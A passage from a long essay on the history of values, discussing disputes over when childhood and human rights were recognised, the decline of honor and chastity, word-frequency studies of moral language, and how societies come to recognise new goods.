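He also reasoned that, because so many infants died, parents could not let themselves become very attached to them. He cited the essayist Michel de Montaigne, who was unsure whether he had lost two babies or three. According to Times Higher Education's *The Canon*, this claim provoked scholars more than anything else in the book. Some replied by documenting how deeply medieval and Renaissance parents grieved.

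Part of the dispute was over what Ariès meant when he said that medieval society lacked the *sentiment* of childhood. The French word can mean either a feeling or an awareness, and his English translator wrote "idea". Ariès insisted that he did not mean parents had no affection for their children. But he also wrote that the child did not "matter" to early families as it does to modern ones, so it was reasonable for readers to think that he did.

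Other historians, including Lawrence Stone, held that parents were once cold and later grew kinder. In the 1980s, Linda Pollock tested this claim using 496 British and American diaries and autobiographies and another 27 unpublished manuscripts, with sources dating back to the sixteenth century. She collected every passage about children and compared the periods. Parents recorded no more beatings or abuse in the early diaries than in the later ones, and some nineteenth-century parents were harsher than those in earlier periods.

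Pollock's count is a serious problem for Stone. It is less of a problem for Ariès, who thought modern schools and families had brought children more discipline and less freedom. Her sources also begin in about 1500, so they cannot show what anyone thought in 1200.

Nicholas Orme's *Medieval Children* (2001) fills that gap for England. Schwarz (2002), in a review also titled *Medieval Children*, calls the range of Orme's material breathtaking. It includes school primers, poems, coroners' records and old shoes. Coroners investigated sudden deaths in poor families as well as rich ones, so their records describe what village toddlers were doing when they drowned or fell. First Things' *Medieval Children* lists toys and games among Orme's evidence. Someone in medieval London cast small metal knights for sale, which suggests that society did not think of children as inadequate adults.

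Texts show that medieval people had a concept of childhood. Medieval scholars divided life into ages, with infancy lasting until seven and boyhood or girlhood until about fourteen, and church law did not hold small children responsible for sins. Burials are evidence that people cared about their children. The church refused to bury unbaptized babies in consecrated ground, and in the late fourteenth century Hereford Cathedral got permission to lock its precinct partly because people were secretly burying such babies there.

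Orme concluded that Ariès was wrong in substance as well as in detail, and Works in Progress' *Did medieval people love their children* agrees that his view is "just not true". His view survives mainly among the general public. But King (2007), in *Concepts of Childhood*, credits his book with setting off decades of research on a neglected subject.

Ariès was right that early medieval painters drew children who didn't look like children. But they were mostly painting sacred scenes by established conventions, and had little reason to record how a real four-year-old looked. I think his mistake was to look for childhood in its modern form, with its own clothes and portraits, and to conclude that there was no childhood when he could not find that form. Retrospect Journal's *How have historians challenged Philippe Aries' theory of childhood* (2026) reports a similar objection from Pollock, that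 anyone who defines childhood by modern Western standards will leave many children out of its history.

One ideal of childhood may still have been new, even though the concept and the practices were old. Medieval people knew that children were different and loved them, but it does not follow that they admired childhood or thought adults had lost something by growing up. Those ideas may well be more recent. Similarly, people fell in love long before they thought love should decide whom they married.

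### When did human rights begin?

Ariès's critics have largely won. Historians still disagree about when human rights emerged, and that dispute is harder to settle because its two best-known participants are not quite dating the same thing.

Lynn Hunt (2007), in *Inventing Human Rights*, dates the beginning of human rights to the eighteenth century. For her, human rights must be natural, meaning that people have them just by being human; equal, meaning the same for everyone; and universal, meaning that they apply everywhere. They must also have political content. The American Declaration of Independence (1776) and the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen (1789) meet these requirements, but the English Bill of Rights of 1689 does not, because it claimed the "ancient rights and liberties" of the English. Hunt partly credits novels for the change. She recognizes that the men who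 declared these rights excluded slaves, women and people without property, but she finds it more remarkable that a slaveowner like Thomas Jefferson spoke of the rights of all men at all.

Some people at the time also thought that something new had happened, and others were angry at the suggestion. The British politician Edmund Burke wrote in 1790 that "no discoveries are to be made, in morality".

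Samuel Moyn, reviewing Hunt's book for The Nation, replied that the rights of 1789 were different from today's human rights. Revolutionaries claimed their rights as citizens, to found or take over a state. Today's human rights protect people against their own states, and an international movement supports them by gathering information about abuses and shaming governments. Moyn suggested that the French Revolution therefore did not invent human rights in this sense.

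In "Human Rights in History," an essay in *The Nation*, Moyn dates the breakthrough of human rights to the 1970s. President Jimmy Carter declared an "absolute" commitment to human rights in his inaugural address in January 1977, and Amnesty International won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. The *New York Times* printed the phrase "human rights" five times as often in 1977 as in any earlier year.

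Moyn also writes that "human rights" entered the English language in the 1940s, but Jefferson used the phrase in 1806, when he congratulated Congress on the coming end of American participation in the slave trade. The mistake does little harm to Moyn's argument, because an early use of the phrase does not prove that the concept existed then. Hunt herself says that Jefferson meant something more passive by "human rights" than by "natural rights", and that he drew no conclusions about the slaves at home.

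In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of International Human Rights Law*, the law professor Jenny Martinez argues that this law began in the nineteenth century. Britain persuaded, bribed and threatened other countries into treaties against the slave trade, and the treaties set up international courts that freed about 80,000 people. States were therefore using international law to protect people who were not their citizens, with a mass movement behind them, long before Carter. The legal scholar Philip Alston objected that a search of 400 pages of pamphlets from the 1780s and 1790s found "rights" only 28 times and "human rights" never. Martinez (2013), in *Human Rights and History*, replied that historians had long ago established the role of rights in abolitionist thought, but she agreed with him that the dispute over dates is partly about definitions.

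Hoffmann (2016), in *Human Rights and History*, proposes a still later date, the 1990s. He argues that human rights only then became a basic concept of world politics, one that people fought over but could not do without. In the 1970s and 1980s, activists were as likely to speak of solidarity as of human rights.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify what each historian is dating. Hunt dates a belief about who has rights, Martinez a use of international law, Moyn a movement with a creed, and Hoffmann the time when a concept became indispensable. Hunt and Moyn can therefore agree that the French deputies proclaimed universal rights in 1789 and that Amnesty became famous in the 1970s.

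Hunt and Moyn still disagree about causes, and no definition will settle that disagreement. Hunt thinks that once people had declared equal rights, excluded groups kept claiming them, and that this process leads from 1789 to the Universal Declaration of 1948. Moyn thinks people took up human rights in the 1970s mainly because they had lost faith in revolution and other grand schemes. Replying to Hoffmann in *The End of Human Rights History*, Moyn (2016) insists that historians cannot avoid the question by listing every factor, because they still have to say which ones mattered most.

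Definitions can also make novelty too easy to find. The Immanent Frame's *Not Church history* (2015) accuses Moyn of flirting with a "historical nominalism" in which any modification produces a new concept. By that reasoning, any good could count as new, and privacy could count as new each time cameras improved. Moyn has the opposite complaint about Hunt. He says she treats human rights as something people only had to notice and accept, like the fact that the earth goes round the sun.

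Hunt's question is more useful for a list of goods, since people can believe that everyone has equal rights without organizing a movement. Younger historians have mostly stopped looking for a single starting point. Jiménez Botta (2026) reports in *Beyond the Search for Origins* that they also no longer strictly separate citizens' rights before the 1970s from universal rights afterwards.

### How dates go wrong

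Ariès argued from silence, inferring that something did not exist because he did not find it in his sources. Such an argument can be good if the sources would probably have mentioned the thing had it existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a society valued something, and a 90% chance that a writer there would have mentioned it if so. If the writer doesn't mention it, the chance that the society valued it drops to about 9%. But if the writer had only a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance drops only to about 47%. Aristotle's list in the *Rhetoric* is close to the first case, because he meant it to be complete, while medieval religious painting is much closer to the second.

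Historians of human rights are also tempted to treat silence as evidence of absence. Humanity's *Theses on the philosophy of human rights history* finds it odd that in two hundred years nobody before Hunt wrote a book devoted to the Enlightenment's significance for human rights. Historians often overlook subjects for a long time, as they did with children, so the lack of an earlier book may not mean that the subject was absent.

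People who wrote a lot are also a poor sample of the population. Pollock's diarists were literate and had time to write, and the little boys in robes came from well-off families. Recent history has the same problem. Jiménez Botta praises a book on how Germans responded to genocides abroad, but complains that it covers politicians and newspapers at length and voters very little.

Laws rarely reflect a single motive, so they are weaker evidence than their exact dates make them seem. After Parliament banned British participation in the slave trade, planters in the British West Indies wanted other countries banned too, so that French rivals could not keep buying cheap new slaves. Martinez counts these planters among the supporters of the treaties against the trade. Reading the treaties as a measure of sympathy for Africans would mistakenly count the planters as humanitarians.

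Finally, a historian may study Europe and then generalize to all of humanity. Ariès worked mostly on France. Critics have made the same complaint about dating human rights to the 1970s, because that date rests so much on Western governments and organizations, and Jiménez Botta describes newer work on the Mughal Empire, Haiti and colonial Africa. A European date can be accurate for Europe, but it doesn't show that nobody elsewhere had thought of the good earlier.

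The table shows how the four goods are graded by these standards. It leaves out evidence from words, the weakest guide, and the grades in the last column apply only to the ideal.

| Good | Practice | Concept | Ideal | Main weakness of the evidence | Case that the ideal was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Ancient | Ancient for seclusion; general right over personal information from 1890 | Date uncertain | Silence about crowding; law read as feeling | Weak |
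| Love match | Old, in Europe and elsewhere | Old | Widespread in Europe from the eighteenth century | Letters of the literate; European sample | Fair for Europe, weak elsewhere |
| Wilderness | Enjoyment ancient; large legal reserves from the nineteenth century | Ancient in religious form | Secular defense of unseen nature from about 1900 | A few famous authors, mostly Western | Fair for the secular form only |
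| Authenticity | Looking inward is old | Following one's own nature is ancient | An original way of life for each person, late eighteenth century | Mostly philosophers and novelists | Good for European writers, unknown for everyone else |

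## Why did honor, piety, chastity and martial glory lose standing?

Honor, piety, chastity and martial glory lost admirers in Europe and America while privacy and authenticity were gaining them. The people who prized these four goods thought that someone who had them lived a better life, though the four are easy to mistake for merely rules, such as never letting an insult pass or never sleeping with anyone but one's spouse.

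### What the four goods were

Longabaugh (2025), in *An Inquiry into Honor*, defines honor as the respect a member of a group can claim because he is known for keeping its code. First Things' *Exhortation* calls it a chief value of the ancient world, for Jews, Greeks and Romans. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ranked honor as the greatest of the external goods, those outside a person's body and mind. But he denied that it was the highest good, because it depends on the people who bestow it and because people want it partly to reassure themselves that they are good.

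Martial glory is honor won in battle, especially fame that outlasts the fighter. In the *Iliad*, Achilles can go home and live long, or die young at Troy and be famous forever. Doubts about choosing glory are nearly as old. In the *Odyssey*, his ghost says he would rather be a poor man's hired hand than king of all the dead.

Roman *pietas* was devotion to gods, parents and country. Piety mattered even more to medieval Christians, because Thomas Aquinas and others taught that perfect happiness consists in seeing God. Piety has lost less standing than honor, chastity and martial glory. Finnis still lists religion as a basic good, and most people belong to a religion.

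Chastity meant fidelity for married people and abstinence for everyone else. The Catholic Church also ranked virginity above marriage, and in 1563 the Council of Trent condemned anyone who denied that remaining a virgin is "better and more blessed" than marrying.

### From honor to dignity

In a 1970 essay on the obsolescence of honor, the sociologist Peter Berger observed that people who claim to have lost their honor or their chastity are more likely to amuse others than to get their sympathy.

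Berger thought honor lost standing because people stopped finding their identity in their social roles. *Teaching Honor and Dignity* quotes his contrast between honor, "a direct expression of status", and dignity, which belongs to a person "divested of all socially imposed roles or norms". A knight was most truly himself in armor, under his family's coat of arms, whereas modern people tend to think the real person is the one underneath. Berger attributed the shift to modern institutions, which change too quickly for people to find a stable identity in them. If he was right, the same search for a self behind one's social role that made authenticity attractive also made honor hard to understand.

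He saw some loss in the change, but he also credited the idea of dignity with real moral gains, including rights for people who had no status to defend. He expected honor to return in some form, because he doubted that people could live for long without stable institutions.

Sources date the decline differently. Appiah, writing for Reset DOC, notes that honor appears regularly in Montesquieu, Hume, Smith and Kant, but that the word appears only three times in the index to John Stuart Mill's 33 volumes of collected works. In *Honor*, Bowman (2007) dates the collapse of Western honor culture to 1914–1975 and names modern warfare, therapy and feminism as causes. Philosophers had therefore mostly lost interest in honor well before most soldiers did. Modern warfare is a plausible cause of the decline of martial glory, because a shell fired from miles away kills soldiers whether or not they are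 brave.

### Hume on chastity

David Hume's *Treatise III* (1740) explains chastity without appealing to religion. Human children need care for many years, so it helps if both parents provide it. A man will help willingly only if he believes the children are his, but he cannot check, and courts can seldom prove adultery. Society therefore attaches severe shame to infidelity in women and trains girls to dislike anything that might lead to it.

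Hume thought people applied the rule of chastity more widely than its purpose required, for instance to women too old to have children. He also thought this purpose explained why people judged men more leniently. Mattey explains in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that Hume chose this case to support his theory that the duties of justice arise from the general interests of society.

On this account, female chastity is an instrumental good, so it should lose standing when people have other ways to prevent or settle doubts about paternity. The timing fits fairly well, since attitudes to sex before marriage relaxed quickly after the contraceptive pill arrived in the 1960s. In the nineteenth century, English novelists still based plots on the system Hume described. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books describes women's virtue in those novels as guaranteeing that a man's children "are really his".

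Hume's explanation does not work for monks, who have no heirs to worry about. He later dismissed celibacy as one of the "monkish virtues", which he thought served no purpose. A monk could reply that Hume assumes a virtue must be useful or agreeable to someone, which is the point in dispute.

### MacIntyre on lost practices

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offered a more general explanation in *After Virtue* (1981). He argued that virtues make sense within practices, which are shared activities with goods of their own. A child who plays chess only to win candy has every reason to cheat. Once he cares about the skill and imagination that chess requires, cheating would deprive him of what he wants. MacIntyre held that people need virtues such as honesty and courage to obtain such goods, and that they also need a shared understanding of what a whole human life is for. In *The Denial of the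 Moral as Lived Experience*, Hunter (2024) describes what was lost as "shared coherent narratives".

When a practice disappears, people may keep the rule and forget its point. MacIntyre's example was Hawaii, where King Kamehameha II abolished the old taboos in 1819 with little resistance. MacIntyre inferred that people had already lost the beliefs that once made sense of the taboos. Similarly, a ban on sex before marriage may look arbitrary to someone who has no vows to keep and no estate to pass on.

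If MacIntyre is right, honor should survive where people still share a code and a demanding activity, and it does. Longabaugh considers the military the best modern example and discusses American prisoners of war in North Vietnam. At universities, by contrast, honor codes have shrunk to rules about academic honesty, which he points out most colleges enforce without mentioning honor. MacIntyre's account may explain why a virtue declined, but it doesn't show whether the decline was bad, since dueling also had a shared code.

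### How honor helped end dueling and foot-binding

Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010), whose subject he revisited in *The Life of Honor* (2023), that honor helped to end several cruel practices, including some that it had long upheld. British gentlemen knew the moral arguments against dueling, and the law and the churches condemned it, but they went on dueling for centuries. Tocqueville noticed in *Democracy in America* that people could regard refusing a duel as "at the same time virtuous and dishonorable".

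According to Appiah, dueling stopped bringing honor. When the Duke of Wellington fought a duel as prime minister in 1829, the press ridiculed him. Men of lower rank had also begun to fight duels, so dueling no longer marked anyone as a gentleman. Within a few decades the practice had died out in Britain.

In China, bound feet had for centuries helped girls from respectable families marry well. In the 1890s, reformers such as Kang Youwei appealed to honor to oppose the custom, arguing that it made China look ridiculous to foreigners. Families also joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

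Those promises make the case harder to interpret, because they meant that a girl with natural feet could still find a husband. That might have persuaded parents who cared nothing about China's reputation. The duel is better evidence for Appiah, because little else about it had changed. But both cases concern honor as a motive, and a motive can be useful without being good for its own sake.

### What word counts can show

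Psychologists have tried to measure these declines by counting words in books. In *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined in twentieth century America*, Kesebir and Kesebir (2012) tested whether moral words became rarer in Google's collection of scanned American books from 1901 to 2000. Eight of ten general moral terms did, including "conscience" and "decency", as did 74% of fifty words for particular virtues. Doll (2012) lists "honor", "purity", "modesty", "faith" and "bravery" among the words that became less common, and Christianity Today's *The De-moralization of American Culture* quotes a drop of 65% for "bravery".

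The fifty words did not include "piety", "chastity" or "glory". They did include "love", which also became rarer in books during the same century that American students became far less willing to marry without love. A word can evidently become rarer in books even as people place more value on what it names.

*Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) tracked 304 words and word stems in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. It sorted them into six sets, scaled each word's frequency so that its peak year equaled 100, and averaged the scores within each set. Words about purity, which The Conversation's *Changing morals* links to sanctity and piety, declined steeply until about 1980 and then rose sharply. Words for impurity followed almost the same path (a correlation of 0.99), which suggests that during the decline authors were writing less about the whole subject,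 not that they had come to prefer impurity. Words about loyalty to one's group rose throughout the century, so the figures do not support the simple account that individualism replaced all older values.

Even the basic trend is uncertain. Prinzing reanalyzed the use of the Kesebirs' fifty words from 1800 to 2022 with a model that estimates the trend for all the words together. He found a steep fall in the nineteenth century, no significant change in the twentieth, and a rise since 2000.

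In Language Log's *Lexico-cultural decay?*, the linguist Mark Liberman examined how often ordinary words decline by having a program pick ten at random from Dickens's novels. Eight of them, including "narrow" and "sport", were rarer in Google's book collection in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first. One likely reason is that the collection came to include more scientific writing and more garbled scans, which reduce the share of other words. In a collection with a steadier mix of sources, "God" averaged 284 uses per million words in the first half of the century and 304 in the second, which is evidence against a general collapse of religious language.

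Counts of moral words can mislead in other ways. Underwood (2012), in *how not to do things with words*, points out that moral words may decline because publishers print fewer books of certain kinds, such as guides to good conduct. John McWhorter, in The New Republic, objects that new expressions replace old ones, so people who no longer write "humbleness" may write "down to earth". Researchers also tend to find the decline where they expect it. Language Log's *Ngram morality* (2013) compares three papers. One places the crucial change around 1880, another across the twentieth century and the third after 1960, and each date fits its author's view of what went wrong.

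At best, these counts measure how much attention books gave to a subject. Ramezani (2026) presents a method for tracing when a concept gains or loses moral meaning, which is closer to what we want to know about chastity, but the method would still measure what people wrote.

### Where honor is still strong

In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that honor still shapes behavior in the American South. White men there were more likely than northerners to kill someone in an argument, but no more likely to kill during crimes such as robbery. In an experiment at the University of Michigan, an accomplice bumped into male students in a corridor and swore at them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners.

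Nisbett and Cohen traced this to settlers from herding regions of Scotland and Ireland. Thieves can easily drive off a herd, so where the law was weak, a man protected his animals by being known to fight back. Later tests have given mixed results. Chu, Rivera and Loftin reanalyzed county homicide figures in 2000 and did not find the support that earlier work had reported for the herding explanation. But the economist Pauline Grosjean found in 2014 that southern counties with more Scots-Irish settlers in 1790 still had higher homicide rates, a pattern that did not hold outside the South.

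Similar norms survive in smaller groups elsewhere. *Book Review: Why Honor Matters* mentions the maxim "snitches get stitches" and sports feuds that players settle without the league. All this is good evidence that honor still moves people, but we cannot learn from a student's cortisol level whether having honor makes his life better.

### Error, loss or a new name

People who stopped prizing honor may have corrected an error, or lost sight of a real good, or kept the good under another name.

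The argument that people were wrong to value honor is that it raises some people by lowering others. Hot Air's *Does honor matter?* (2018) describes honor as something "that women pay the price for", with honor killings as the worst example. Longabaugh replies that love and loyalty also lead people to do terrible things, and nobody rejects them for that reason. His reply works against complaints about what people do for honor, but less well against the complaint about rank, because honor can't distinguish anyone if everyone has it.

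Those who think we have lost a real good usually praise honor for its effects. The New Atlantis' *Honor's Champion*, a review of the political theorist Sharon Krause's work, calls honor "more reliable than altruistic obligations to others and braver than self-interest". Longabaugh also values honor because it motivates people and helps them endure hardship. These arguments support honor as an instrumental good, so they would not justify adding it to a list of intrinsic goods.

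A better argument would start from deserved esteem. Patty (2017) notes that we still honor scientists for great discoveries. Suppose a scientist dies and a rival secretly takes credit for her discovery. Many people would think she had lost something, although she would never suffer from it.

Much of honor survives under other names. The encyclopedia article *Honor* says that moral philosophers commonly treat it as a matter of conscience, the absence of self-reproach, which is close to what people now call integrity. Honor's claim to respect survives as dignity. Pecknold (2021) reports MacIntyre's observation that Roman *dignitas* depended on rank and family, so "dignity" used to mean something nearer to honor. But people don't have to earn human dignity and can't lose it. Neither "integrity" nor "dignity" covers the esteem that people win by doing something well.

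Chastity lost standing only in part. If Hume was right about its purpose, shaming women was at most a crude solution to a practical problem, and people were wrong to think a woman's worth depended on her virginity. Fidelity within marriage has kept its standing, though people now call it fidelity rather than chastity. Most Americans accept sex before marriage but tell pollsters that affairs are wrong. They now expect husbands as well as wives to be faithful, which is stricter than the custom Hume described.

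Rolheiser, in *chastity and the enchantment of life*, thinks that in losing chastity we have lost a real good. He does not mean celibacy, since he counts his happily married parents among the most chaste people he ever met. He too argues mainly from effects, calling chastity "partially the key to everything", including joy and family. The bishops at Trent made the bolder claim that a virgin's life is better in itself. That claim depends heavily on piety, because the purpose of staying a virgin was to give God an undivided life. Someone who doesn't believe in God will probably think that the bishops were wrong, and that many older accounts of the good life also ranked the wrong things highest.

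A list of goods can therefore be wrong because of what it includes as well as what it omits. At least one modern list is wrong in one of these ways, since Frankena and Finnis disagreed about honor. People have dropped goods over time as well as added them, which complicates any inference from past omissions to present ones. If deserved esteem is an intrinsic good, some present lists omit a good that Aristotle recognized.

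## How do societies come to recognize a good?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests looking at how a change in moral norms came about. If people changed their norms because they learned something, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. But contraceptives and artillery helped to change opinions of chastity and martial glory without anyone learning from them what makes a life good. The rise of privacy or the love match might also have had causes that give us no reason to trust the newer opinion.

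### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill complained that individual spontaneity was "hardly recognised by the common modes of thinking as having any intrinsic worth". In effect, he was saying that his contemporaries' list of goods was incomplete. He also described a way to find missing goods through "experiments of living". Because people are fallible and usually know only part of the truth, he thought they should be free to try different ways of life at their own risk and see what each is worth in practice.

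Mill treated custom as evidence of what earlier people had learned, and called it absurd to live as if they had learned nothing. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it, and a custom that suits most people may not suit an unusual person. He also argued that people who follow custom merely because it is custom get no practice in "discerning or in desiring what is best". Even people who don't want to experiment benefit when others do, because they can watch and copy what works.

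Popper and Hänni (2023), in *Moral Experiments*, argue that acting can teach us things that imagining cannot, so we may need to try another way of life and not just imagine it. They cite a study in which people could let five mice receive an electric shock or shock one mouse instead. People who believed the mice were real were more likely than people who only imagined the choice to shock the one. This is evidence that people choose differently when something is at stake, though not that they choose better. Popper and Hänni add that experimenters bear the burden of a failure while everyone can learn from it, so there will be too few experiments unless society reduces that burden.

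Mill's upbringing is the most famous example. *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) treats his life as a test of Jeremy Bentham's view that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and that equal amounts of it are equally good, whatever they come from. Mill's father shared this view and tried to train his son to take pleasure in whatever benefits humanity. In the autumn of 1826, when he was 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He recounts in his *Autobiography* (1873) that the answer was "No!" and that he seemed to have nothing left to live for.

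He went on working mechanically through the winter. Then he read a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel in which a boy promises, after his father's death, to be everything to his family. Mill wept, and his depression began to lift. In 1828 he read William Wordsworth, whose poems about the feelings that natural beauty arouses helped him further. He concluded that his education had neglected the feelings, and he came to count "the internal culture of the individual" among the main necessities of human well-being.

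According to *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024), Anderson thinks a conception of the good passes such a test if the person living by it finds it compelling and it explains both the crisis and the recovery. On her reading, Bentham's theory failed because it gave Mill no remedy.

A follower of Bentham could answer that the theory can explain Mill's breakdown. Mill was getting no pleasure out of life, so the theory implies that his life was going badly. If Wordsworth cheered him up, it implies that he should read more Wordsworth. Mill says he never wavered in thinking that happiness is the aim of life. His breakdown counts more clearly against his father's theory of education, which relied on praise and blame to teach children to take lasting pleasure in the right things.

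Mill's episode is also only one case. He was already in "a dull state of nerves" when he asked himself the question, and he began to recover more than a year before Wordsworth helped him. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* notes that some scholars suspect he had an underlying condition and constructed the philosophical story afterwards. The episode is better evidence about how a person can come to notice a good than about whether Bentham was wrong.

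When an experiment involves a whole community, the organizer may control what the participants think of it. In the early nineteenth century, the industrialist Robert Owen ran the Scottish mill village of New Lanark as an experiment. He provided better housing and schooling, and made large profits. Schliesser points out that Owen did not share his data and that villagers learned his principles from a very early age. Villagers raised to believe the principles would have found it hard to report that they didn't work.

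### Novels

Hunt argues that eighteenth-century novels written as letters helped readers see that ordinary people had inner lives like their own. In a talk, Hunt drew the lesson that "equality has to be learned" (Harvard Gazette, 2008). Few people can try living as a servant, but readers of Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) could follow a young maidservant's thoughts for several hundred pages as she wrote home about her employer's attempts to seduce her. A French cleric remarked in 1742 that one could not enter a house without finding a copy. Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie*, also known as *The New Heloise*, was just as popular.

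The timing Hunt points to is suggestive, but many other things changed in the same decades. The London Review of Books observes that she did not choose the fiction that most directly confronted injustice, such as Voltaire's *Candide*. This weakens her argument less than it seems to, because her claim is about getting used to other people's feelings, which a love story may help readers do better than a satire. Hunt acknowledges the more serious difficulty that men identified with Richardson's and Rousseau's heroines and still did not give women equal rights. Olympe de Gouges, who demanded those rights, was guillotined in 1793.

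Psychologists have tested a small part of Hunt's claim. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in *Science* that reading a few pages of literary fiction made people better at telling what others feel. Participants read a short text and then named the emotion in 36 photographs of people's eyes. In the first of five experiments, people who had read literary fiction got about two more photographs right than people who had read nonfiction.

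The result has not held up well. In 2016 Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues pooled attempts by three research groups, with 792 participants, and found no such benefit. A large project that repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* also failed to reproduce it in 2018. Panero's team did find that people who had read more fiction over their lives scored higher, but that may be because perceptive people enjoy novels more. These findings don't refute Hunt, because reading *Clarissa*, Richardson's very long later novel, takes weeks, and these participants read for minutes. Recognizing an emotion is also different from caring about it, since swindlers need to be good at reading faces too.

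### Television

The evidence that stories change how people live is much better for television. Shows may reflect changes in values that have already happened, but La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, got around this by using the gradual spread of Globo, the network that made most of Brazil's soap operas. The families in these shows were much smaller than real ones. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had only one.

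Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so La Ferrara and colleagues were able to use census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare women who could receive it with women who could not yet. Access to Globo lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about half a percentage point, or 5% of the average. That is roughly the difference associated with 1.6 more years of schooling. The effect was strongest among poorer women and among women well into their childbearing years, which suggests they decided to stop having children sooner.

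Parents' choice of names suggests that the soap operas themselves mattered, not just having a television. In areas with the signal, the 20 most popular baby names had about a 33% chance of including the name of a main character from that year's soap operas, compared with about 8.5% in areas without it.

In a 2009 article, Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied cable television in rural India. They interviewed women in 180 villages in 2001, 2002 and 2003, a period in which 21 of the villages got cable. Women in those 21 villages became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife or that they wanted their next child to be a boy, and more likely to have a say in household decisions. They also had fewer children. On these measures, between 45% and 70% of the gap between rural and urban women disappeared within two years.

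Women who watch urban dramas may learn what an educated interviewer wants to hear, so their reported attitudes may have changed more than their actual attitudes. The fall in births is harder to explain that way. Cable did not reach villages at random, but Jensen and Oster found that attitudes had not been changing faster in the villages that were about to get it.

Did these viewers learn that something was good? Indian women who stopped accepting beatings may well have seen that a marriage could be different. The Brazilian case is more ambiguous, because Aristotle listed having many children as part of happiness and would have said that Globo's viewers were losing sight of a good. Television can presumably spread a mistake as easily as a discovery, and measuring its effect on births doesn't show which it spread.

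### Scarcity and threat

People often name a good when they are about to lose it. Warren and Brandeis defended privacy when cameras and gossip columns threatened it, and Americans fought to save Hetch Hetchy after most of the continent's wild land had gone. Mill thought the same had happened to individuality. He wrote that in some early societies strong people had too much of it and it was hard to make them obey rules, but that by his day the danger was too few "personal impulses and preferences". If he was right, an early author who praised obedience and never mentioned individuality may have been giving sensible advice for the time.

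In a more personal example from Popper and Hänni, a soldier who sees others die around him may perceive something about the value of life because life now seems precarious. Most soldiers presumably thought life was valuable before the war, so this soldier is appreciating a familiar good more fully rather than recognizing a new one.

Scarcity can also make people want something more even when they learn nothing new about it. In a 1975 experiment, Stephen Worchel and colleagues offered students a cookie from a jar that held either ten cookies or two. Students found the cookies from the nearly empty jar more desirable, especially if they had just seen the supply fall from ten to two. But they did not think those cookies tasted any better.

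Scarcity alone does not make people value something. Honor became scarcer in the twentieth century, and few people organized to save it. People who fought to protect wild land usually admired it already, often from books and paintings, so scarcity probably made an existing feeling urgent.

Another reason to be careful with cases of scarcity is that earlier people's willingness to give up a plentiful good is weak evidence that they failed to see its value. When nearly a whole continent is wild, clearing one valley destroys very little of the wilderness and may feed a village. A settler who cleared it could have been right to do so even if wild nature has always been an intrinsic good.

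### New facts

People sometimes fail to mention a good because they think it can't be lost. The historian Tom Moynihan argues that this is why earlier thinkers did not worry about human extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, he attributes this to the principle of plenitude, the assumption that whatever can happen will happen, and in stronger versions that it will happen again and again. On this view, if humanity disappeared, it or something like it would eventually return.

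Moynihan finds the assumption in Aristotle. In his reconstruction, Aristotle reasoned that if a species could vanish forever, this would already have happened in an infinite past, but the world is full of species, so they must be imperishable. Even the Roman poet Lucretius, who thought that the world would one day fall apart, wrote that no kind of thing has a last member and that other worlds have their own peoples. Christians expected the world to end with God's judgment, which would complete the moral order instead of cutting it short.

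Geology helped undermine this confidence. By the nineteenth century, naturalists had evidence that the earth had existed for a very long time without intelligent life. Because intelligence had appeared on this planet only recently, people could no longer assume that it had already achieved everything it might. Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) is, according to Moynihan, the first novel about human extinction in the modern sense.

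He acknowledges that most human thoughts left no record, and he compares himself to a paleontologist, who should never assume that the oldest known fossil was the first animal of its kind. He says he would change his mind if someone found a writer from 300 BC who discussed humanity's future with as much insight and detail as a present-day specialist. That is a very high bar, since a single ancient remark that it would be terrible if people died out forever would not meet it but would still show that someone had recognized extinction as a loss.

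Moynihan's explanation also leaves open whether anyone's values changed. People who believed that humanity would always return had no reason to say how much its survival mattered to them. If a geologist had persuaded Aristotle that humanity might not return, he might have been horrified at once. If so, his silence came from a mistaken belief about nature, and we can infer little from it about what he would have valued.

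### People whom nobody had asked

Slavery is the clearest case of a society ignoring people who already knew that the freedom they were denied was good. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled in many societies, but the historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that no lasting, successful moral campaign against slavery arose before the British one of the eighteenth century. He infers that abolition was not inevitable, since otherwise several such campaigns should have started independently. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because once the British movement had spread, others had less chance to begin on their own. In Haiti, enslaved people ended slavery themselves in a revolution that began in 1791.

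Abolition left open what freedom would mean in practice. Abolitionists already recognized freedom as a good, but freed people knew more about what it required. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the labor systems that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living, in which freed people fought over the terms. Many in the American South, for example, refused to return to working in gangs under an overseer. She concludes that they won more freedom than they would have had if white abolitionists had set the terms from their own moral principles.

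Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, argues more generally that philosophers should learn from social movements, including #MeToo. An earlier case shows how a movement can supply a missing concept. In 1975 Carmita Wood applied for unemployment benefits after leaving her job at Cornell University because of a professor's advances, and the state turned her down. The women who met to help her found that nearly all of them had been through something similar and that it had no name. They decided to call it "sexual harassment". The philosopher Miranda Fricker later used the case to argue that people can suffer an injustice because their society lacks the concepts to make sense of it.

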